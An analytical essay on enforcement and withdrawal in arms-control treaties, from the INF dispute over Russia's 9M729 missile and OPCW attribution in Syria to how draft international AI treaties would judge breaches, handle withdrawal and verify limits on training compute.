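Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows how expectations about enforcement affect the way governments bargain over a treaty's terms. If governments expect that nobody will be able to enforce a deal, they have no reason to negotiate seriously and may sign something vague, or nothing at all. But they have more reason to hold out for better terms if they expect the deal to last.

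In Fearon's model, the two governments split a benefit worth 1 a year, so one gets *z* and the other gets 1 − *z*. A government that cheats gets *a* a year until the other side detects the cheating and responds, after which cooperation ends for good and each government loses *c* a year. *Δ* is the time the cheat has before the response, and *r* is the rate at which governments discount the future. Cheating does not pay the first government if:

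*r* × *Δ* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

With an even split (*z* = 0.5), *a* = 2, *c* = 1 and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the right-hand side is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The treaty therefore holds if the other side responds within about seven years. If the treaty's collapse would do only a quarter as much harm, the limit falls to about four years. These numbers are invented, but 11 years passed between Russia's first tests of the disputed missile and the American exit from the INF Treaty.

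A judge could shorten or lengthen that delay. A quick ruling might persuade hesitant allies to act sooner. But if the injured state had to wait for a verdict before responding, the cheat would gain time. Nicaragua's case against the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) took more than two years, and the evidence there was much easier to obtain than evidence about a secret missile.

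Fearon's model also helps explain why governments might refuse a judge. In one of his examples, two governments that discount the future by 10 per cent a year reach agreement within a year 63 per cent of the time. By the same formula, the figure falls to 39 per cent if they discount it by 5 per cent, because a better deal is then worth a longer wait. Fearon does not discuss courts, but a binding judge should also delay agreement, since it would make every definition in a treaty count for longer. The negotiators of SALT II, for instance, could hardly have left the rule on encryption vague if they had expected a judge to interpret it.

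Governments have accepted binding rulings on trade, so the prospect of a judge does not always prevent agreement. But a country that loses a trade case loses some exports, and can often pay compensation instead of changing its policy. A country that wrongly loses an arms case may have to give up a weapon it thinks it needs.

Judges also cannot stop a treaty from becoming a worse deal for one side. Fearon notes that governments often reopen a deal when the balance of power shifts. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, nobody disagreed about the facts, so a judge would have had nothing to decide.

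### Naming the user of a chemical weapon

Russia has already opposed an outside body that assigned blame. Until 2017, a joint team from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, investigated who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It blamed the army of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, an ally of Moscow. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017, as Arms Control Today's *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference* recounts. It then vetoed attempts in the Security Council to restart the investigations, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

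Britain took the question to the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto. On 27 June 2018 they voted to have the organisation's staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. SIPRI records 82 votes in favour, 24 against and 26 abstentions, after members rejected five proposed amendments.

In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), Russia's delegate expressed "categorical disagreement" with the decision. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) complained that the decision politicised the OPCW, and that its members had no right to assess the work of the earlier joint team because they had not created it. Russia also refused to rule out leaving the OPCW, which it called a "sinking Titanic", according to The New Arab's *Global chemical arms body gains new powers, Russia says may quit*.

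Russia stayed in the OPCW and fought the decision there. In November 2018 Russia and China proposed postponing the new team's start, and Russia and its allies contested the OPCW's budget, which members usually approved by consensus. The Moscow Times reported that members would have to vote on the budget for the first time. The effort to curb the new power failed, and the team began work in June 2019.

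The team has less power than a judge. In its fifth report, the OPCW (2026) explains that the team establishes facts but has no authority to make final findings of non-compliance, which it leaves to the member governments. It cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, and it needs only "reasonable grounds" for its conclusions, a lower standard than a criminal court uses. Syria did not cooperate with the investigators until Assad fled the country in December 2024. The new government then opened the country to them, and in January 2026 the team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder near the town of Kafr Zeita more than nine years earlier.

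The Syrian Network for Human Rights counts six attacks that the team has attributed to Assad's forces. In its fourth report, the team blamed the Islamic State group for another, which makes it harder to dismiss the team as a tool of Assad's enemies. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote, the first time they had imposed that penalty on any country. But all six attacks took place before the team existed, so its reports cannot show whether the prospect of exposure deters governments from using chemical weapons.

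Russia has suffered politically, though probably more for its own conduct than for defending Syria. In 2023 it lost its seat on the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council by a single vote. On 24 November 2026 it failed for the third time to win the seat back, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, blamed "bloc discipline" among Western countries in TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*.

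Even so, Russia remains a party to the convention. The Syrian findings were against an ally, so they are little evidence of what Moscow would do if the OPCW formally accused Russia, which could happen. UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body* reports that the OPCW has confirmed a toxic substance in samples from the front in Ukraine, and that Kyiv wants it to name those responsible. The Syria team's mandate does not cover Ukraine.

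### When the United States lost in court

The United States has faced an outside judge, the ICJ, and has ended the Court's jurisdiction over it several times after unwelcome cases. On 6 April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued, it announced that it no longer accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes in Central America, although it had promised to give six months' notice of any such change. When the Court decided that it could still hear the case, the United States refused to take part in the rest of the proceedings and ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. It lost in June 1986, ignored the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

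The second exit concerned foreigners whom American police had arrested without telling them that they could contact their consulates. A treaty on consular relations gives them that right, and an optional protocol let governments take disputes about the treaty to the Court. The United States had relied on the protocol when it successfully sued Iran in 1979 for holding American diplomats hostage. Paraguay, Germany and Mexico later sued the United States, and in March 2004 the Court ruled that American authorities had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans and that American courts must review their cases. Washington withdrew from the protocol a year later.

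The third exit came on 3 October 2018. Iran had sued the United States under their 1955 friendship treaty over renewed sanctions. The Court ordered the United States to let through medicine, food and parts needed for civil aircraft safety. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, announced the same day that the United States was ending the treaty.

The United States left the consular protocol but stayed in the consular treaty because its citizens abroad still needed the treaty's protection. It could reject the Court's jurisdiction and keep the rules because negotiators had put that jurisdiction in a separate agreement. The 1955 treaty with Iran contained its own clause on the Court, so Washington ended the whole treaty. If the INF Treaty had had such a clause, an American government that lost a case might have left that treaty too.

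These cases do not prove that an outside judge would have driven the parties out. The United States lost a consular case to Germany in 2001 and stayed in the protocol for almost four more years. The United States also had little to gain from suing Nicaragua, whereas a judge for the INF Treaty could have ruled against Russia too. But the cases do show that losing can give a powerful government a new reason to leave, as well as a reason to comply.

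### A complaint with nobody to hear it

Russia has also complained that it had no proper judge, or at least acted as if it wanted one. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Both governments denied it and said the laboratories did public-health work. That March, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the UN knew of no such programme but had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

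The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection body. As Dunworth explains, a member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council. The UN secretary-general can order an investigation when somebody alleges that a biological weapon has been used, but Russia was alleging that weapons were being developed. Russia first called a meeting of the convention's members in Geneva, which ended in September without agreement. In October it made the first formal complaint to the Council in the convention's history and proposed a commission of inquiry. On 2 November only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

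The proposal would have failed even without the three Western vetoes, because it needed nine votes and got two. The commission Russia proposed would have consisted of the 15 governments on the Council, including Russia, the United States and their allies, so it would not have been an independent judge.

An independent inspectorate would probably have helped the accused more than Russia. Undecided governments would have given far more weight to an inspection report that found nothing than to an American denial. But in 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States had rejected a draft protocol to the convention that would have created one. It thought inspections would miss real weapons programmes while exposing American defence and business secrets. Russia and the United States have both stayed in the convention despite its lack of an outside judge.

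### The 9M729 before a judge

A judge could have ruled on the INF dispute only if both governments had agreed to one when they signed the treaty in 1987. The timing was poor, because the United States had left the ICJ's general jurisdiction the year before. Moscow was becoming a little more open to the Court, and in 1989 it accepted the Court's jurisdiction over several human rights treaties, but not over arms control. Inspectors with wide access would have been easier to ask for, yet Chayes and Chayes note that the United States backed away from its own demand for unlimited inspections once the Soviet Union accepted it in 1987.

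If the two governments had agreed to an outside judge anyway, and the United States had brought its complaint in 2013, the judge would have asked Russia to produce the missile it had fired from the fixed launcher and show how it differed from the 9M729. Russia could have refused, as Syria refused the OPCW's investigators, and the judge would have had to rule based on American intelligence alone. If Russia had cooperated, experts could have compared the two missiles directly, which nobody outside Russia has done.

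Neither government would have learned much from a ruling, since American officials were already convinced and Russia knew what it had built. A ruling would have mattered most to the European governments, which were slow to endorse the American accusation. If a report had confirmed the violation in 2014 or 2015, before American officials said that Russia had deployed the missile, the Europeans could have pressed Russia together while the missile was easier to scrap. But Russia had kept Crimea despite the sanctions they imposed for its seizure in 2014, so it probably would not have given up a missile under lighter pressure.

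The best argument for a judge is that a judge could have spared Russia the confession that the Obama administration demanded before it would discuss a solution. In one ruling, a judge could have ordered Russia to destroy the missile and the United States to change its launchers in Romania so that they could not fire cruise missiles. Each government could then have told its public that it was obeying the law and had won something in return. Officials on the two sides never put together such a bargain. Russia's January 2019 offer to exchange demonstrations would have left the missile in place.

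The United States might still have left the INF Treaty. It might have rejected a ruling for Russia on the launchers or armed drones, as it had walked away from the ICJ before. If the judge had cleared the 9M729, American officials who were 99 per cent sure of their evidence would still have been about 83 per cent sure, on the figures above. A ruling against Russia would not have limited China's missiles, which the Trump administration also gave as a reason to leave.

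An outside judge could have saved the treaty only if both governments had accepted one in 1987, Russia had cooperated with the case and then destroyed the missile, and the United States had stayed despite its concerns about China. If each of those four steps had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the treaty would have had about a one in 16 chance of surviving. An even chance is generous for most of them, especially the first. Inspectors who reported facts and left the judgement to governments, as the OPCW's team does, would have been easier to accept in 1987, but they could not have issued a ruling that Russia could obey without confessing to a violation.

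## How do draft AI treaties handle compliance and withdrawal?

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system its members may build, but researchers have drafted some, and the drafts borrow heavily from the nuclear agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

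The draft limits training, the computation that produces an AI model. It bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared building open to inspectors.

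Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to prove intent. Intent was one of the difficulties in the 9M729 case.

### A council of two

An Executive Council, which at first has only the United States and China as members, judges compliance. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical staff who run the monitoring.

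Under Article XI, a government that suspects a breach notifies the accused government, the head of the technical staff and the council. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the council and request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours, but no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. If the council finds a breach, it can order extra monitoring, make the government give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which can include military strikes.

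Scher and colleagues set these short deadlines hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting alone. The INF Treaty's commission did not take up Russia's 9M729 missile until years after the United States first complained.

Scher and colleagues write that the council would help in "adjudicating" disputes, but it would not be independent. If the United States accused China, China could apparently block both the inspection and the finding, as Moscow could in the old commissions. The commentary compares the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board votes by majority and no member has a veto. If any other country were accused, the United States and China would judge it together, and it would have no vote. The draft therefore divides its members much as the NPT does, with a few powers exempt from the judgement that the rest accept.

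Under the consensus rule, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing any training run between the two thresholds, so a disagreement stops the run. But if they disagree about an inspection, the suspect faces no action.

A companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would create a stronger judge. It appears on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft's council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by the treaty's members. Each has one vote, and a majority can order a challenge inspection or rule that a country has broken the treaty. Nobody has a veto, so the other members could outvote the United States or China, as Baruch wanted in 1946. The record of the test-ban talks suggests that the great powers would resist this. Scher and colleagues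 expect Washington and Beijing to insist on checking each other with their own intelligence, and their draft requires the technical staff to share everything they learn with both governments.

### Protective actions

Article XII is unusually blunt about what a government may do after it detects a violation, a question Fred Iklé raised. If there is credible evidence that any state is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, a member may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the member should try sanctions first. The attacker must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the attack to annex territory or change a regime. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation.

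Scher and colleagues argue that states would take such steps anyway, and that writing them down makes the threat clearer and easier to limit. They cite the Stuxnet computer attack, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran.

The attacking government would decide for itself whether its evidence was credible. The council would review each action afterwards, but the United States or China could apparently block any criticism of its own actions. A country that thought the evidence was false would be unlikely to feel bound by its promise not to retaliate, and the two countries most likely to be in this position both have nuclear weapons. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, not a dangerous computer program.

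The commentary on the Iranian example leaves out that, after the strikes, the IAEA could no longer verify Iran's most worrying uranium. Bombing a data centre could likewise end the inspections that would show whether the threat was over.

### Leaving under Article XV

The draft has no end date and keeps the supreme-interests clause of the nuclear treaties, which lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A departing member must give 12 months' notice but, unlike under the NPT, does not have to state what those events were.

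During the year, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI once it withdraws. It must either move its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to a place abroad that the council approves, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, it can still face protective actions. *Article XV* of the companion version, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same terms.

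A state that left a nuclear treaty regained the freedom to build what the treaty had banned. Article XV is meant to leave a departing state with less than it had as a member, since only members may own large numbers of AI chips. Scher and colleagues wanted this kind of barrier because sanctions did not stop North Korea, but they acknowledge that earlier treaties offer little precedent for it. In 2005 the European Union proposed a much milder measure, to keep inspecting the equipment of states that left the NPT, and even that proposal failed.

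A government that leaves in order to build powerful AI has no reason to hand over its chips first. Refusing would break the treaty, but the government would be out after 12 months anyway. The other members must then use force or accept the exit. Their legal case would also be weaker, because a former member is no longer bound by its promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues point out that the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after it had left the NPT, but the Council has authority over every member of the United Nations, while an AI coalition would have none over a country that had left it.

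### Four months or twelve?

The workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. It assumes a similar limit on training, with China and the NATO countries as members, but these members cannot switch off each other's chips and may not be able to stop an outsider from catching up.

Finke imagines an outsider that was well behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit, and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the treaty before it overtakes them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned for a site using a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, is 12. The recommendation follows the shorter figure. It is a short period by the standards of other treaties, at the 28th percentile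 of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, though longer than the NPT's three months. (Finke mistakenly gives the NPT's period as six.)

The table works out what each notice period would mean for a member that gives notice as soon as it sees the outsider building.

| Outsider's building time | When the member notices | With 4 months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | At once | Both are ready together | Outsider is 8 months ahead |
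| 4 months | After 2 months | Outsider is 2 months ahead | Outsider is 10 months ahead |
| 12 months | At once | Member is free 8 months early | Both are ready together |
| 12 months | After 2 months | Member is free 6 months early | Outsider is 2 months ahead |

Even four months is enough only if the member notices immediately or the outsider builds slowly. Eight months is a long time in AI, since Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months.

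A long notice period helps when the departing state is the danger, because the others have more time to bargain, impose sanctions or prepare. The history of nuclear treaties only modestly supports this. Six months' notice did not prevent withdrawals from the ABM, INF or Open Skies treaties, though North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that means to cheat may give no notice, as when Russia developed the 9M729 missile while still a party to the INF Treaty.

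The two proposals differ mainly over whether members could stop an outsider from building advanced AI. Scher and colleagues would deny it chips and, as a last resort, attack its data centres, so no member should need to leave quickly. Finke assumes these measures may fail, but would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so.

The chips a country keeps when it leaves a treaty probably matter more than how much notice it gives. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100 chips would reach the banned threshold in under three hours. On the same assumptions, a run a thousand times larger would take about four months. A country that left with its data centres intact could therefore soon train far beyond the old limit, whether it had given four months' notice or 12. Four months might be too short to remove the chips before the country leaves, since the draft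 treaty gives members 120 days just to register their clusters and gather them into declared buildings.

Finke also wants the agreement to last only five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke concedes that companies could spend the last months before a fixed end date preparing to race and lobbying against renewal. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough to make superintelligence safe.

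| | Scher and colleagues | Companion version | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges a breach | United States and China, by consensus | Council of 15, by majority | Left open |
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Notice period | 12 months | 12 months | Four months |
| What the leaver must do | Give up or disable its AI chips and chip-making equipment | The same | Wait out the notice period |
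| Exposure after leaving | Protective actions | Protective actions | Left open |

### Switches, licences and foreign data centres

Some proposals would make leaving physically difficult, so that other members need not rely on the departing state's cooperation. Scher and colleagues describe three such measures but do not include them in Article XV. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. All new chips could have locks that need regular approval from several governments, so that a departing state's chips would stop working if the others withheld approval. Or countries could place their most important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the treaty.

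Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure controls on chips would take two to five years to develop, and they think a determined government could defeat the security on today's chips. A firmware update could add tracking to existing chips, but owners could decline to install it.

The switches and locks would also work only on chips that had them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. China also has a growing chip industry. Their draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, such as military data centres, but a government planning to break out of the treaty might well do so at one of those sites.

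Shared control also creates dangers. If a switch can stop a state from leaving, a government could also use it to punish a member that is complying, perhaps in a dispute over trade or Taiwan, and a hacker might find a way to use it. In a crisis, each government might be tempted to shut down the other's computers before losing its own. Locks that need renewal are slightly less alarming, because a government can withhold approval without taking a hostile step, but they would still leave each country's AI services dependent on its rivals.

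Putting countries' most powerful computers in foreign data centres would make those countries depend on the host. The host could seize the computers, as Baruch feared governments would seize international atomic plants, or give in to pressure from whichever power could threaten it most.

Limits on chip supply would work before a government decided to leave. Article VI lets the council cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that nobody can stockpile them for an exit. The council would also have to approve any transfer of chip-making equipment between members, after considering whether the buyer might withdraw. These limits look more practical than switches, but they would mostly restrain newcomers, and the United States and China would start with the largest stocks.

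### What past treaties used

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 verification provisions in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties used their own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47 per cent of the time.

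The explanation offered is that two governments can inspect each other, but hundreds cannot easily coordinate mutual visits, and that an accused state finds it harder to dismiss the findings of neutral staff as political. However, the figures count the methods governments accepted and don't measure how well those methods worked. They also suggest that an AI treaty might mix the two methods, with the United States and China inspecting each other and an organisation inspecting everyone else. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to that.

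Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. They recommend continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, with site visits when something looks wrong. In their data, every clause that protected national technical means from interference came from a two-party treaty, so they consider such a clause new for an AI treaty with more parties. It may be less new than they suggest, because Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which is open to every state.

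Andersson Sundén and colleagues' most useful idea is to have unusual computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Governments have tended not to demand these inspections when the suspect had a powerful protector. An automatic trigger would remove the veto that weakens the council of two, but it would also send inspectors to many innocent sites, since most data centres would be complying. The United States and China would have to agree in advance to give up their control over inspections.

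*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they had. Nearly 40 per cent had none. The paper counts 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. It classes the INF Treaty and START as independently verified, although the parties to both inspected each other. Its figures therefore show a decline in inspection in general, and are weaker evidence of a decline in outside inspection.

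Wan and colleagues conclude that governments accept verification when they trust each other somewhat and are highly vulnerable to each other, and they think the time when both were true has passed. For autonomous weapons, they suggest copying the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated under a deadline and without a veto. The ban gained 111 signatures, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign. That approach may spread a standard of conduct, but it could not prevent superintelligence if the countries most able to build it stayed out.

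### Where the nuclear comparison holds, and where it fails

The comparison is strongest for hardware, because AI inspectors could track chips the way nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. Satellites can see the largest data centres, and intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 would be much harder to find.

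But inspectors would also have to learn what the chips were doing. Possessing an intermediate-range missile violated the INF Treaty, whereas the same AI chips can run a medical service or train a forbidden model. Inspectors could tell the two uses apart partly from the traffic between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

Inspectors cannot count ideas in the same way. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need about a twenty-seventh as much after three years, and a limit that had seemed cautious might be too loose. The draft therefore restricts research too, and has inspectors interview scientists and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around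 5,000 researchers, but millions of people have basic technical knowledge of the field. Checking what they study would be far more intrusive than weighing a truck outside a missile factory, and much less reliable.

Companies, rather than governments, develop most advanced AI, but treaties can cover companies too. The IAEA already monitors commercial nuclear plants, and American law makes firms comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state could still breach an AI treaty through a company it had failed to supervise, and a judge would have to decide whether the government had known. Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

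AI also changes too quickly for the pace of nuclear diplomacy. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules, adopted in 1997, still largely work, but AI abilities change every six to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A six-year delay, like the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar, could be disastrous with an AI project. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical staff could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the council would have to approve the change within 30 days.

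Two countries matter most in AI, as in the Cold War, but a treaty against superintelligence could tolerate far fewer exceptions. The NPT survived although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues think that one country building superintelligence would endanger everybody. The INF Treaty may therefore be a better guide than the ABM Treaty or New START, because China was outside the treaty and its missiles gave Washington another reason to leave. In Finke's scenario, a member leaves for the same kind of reason.

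### Doubts about the whole idea

President Trump has rejected international limits on AI. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The article also says he has made winning the AI race against China a top priority. A council of the United States and China cannot start work while the United States rejects such limits.

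Finke reports that the heads of two leading AI companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that they would favour slower AI development but were unsure that an international agreement was feasible. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a treaty does not yet exist. They suggest building up to one in stages, starting with a joint declaration and information sharing between Washington and Beijing.

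Scher and colleagues also list several drawbacks of their treaty. It would give up some of the benefits of better AI, end the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and give governments new powers to watch researchers. They answer the charge that this would help authoritarian rulers by arguing that the present race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. But their draft would let the American and Chinese governments together decide which AI systems every other member may train, and amend the treaty without the others' consent. Smaller countries might reasonably object to that even if they shared the fear of superintelligence.

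Another objection to a general halt is that societies should build defences instead, as they have against other dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources than defending against them, and that attackers might strike before defenders are ready. This is a reason for caution about particular AI abilities, but it supports a general halt only if superintelligence is both near and likely to escape control, and experts disagree about that.

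### The Manchester Compact

The most prominent official proposal is much looser than the draft treaties. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

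The independent experts would therefore check companies. None of the four guardrails assigns anyone to judge whether a government has kept the compact, or covers how a government might leave it. If the G20 adopts it as a political declaration, as seems likely, no government will be legally bound, so the compact will need no withdrawal clause. Governments would find it easier to sign for the same reason, but they could also easily ignore it.

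Independent checks on companies could still help a later treaty, because inspectors would learn how to examine AI developers before governments had to agree on who would judge compliance. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham has said the world cannot wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.
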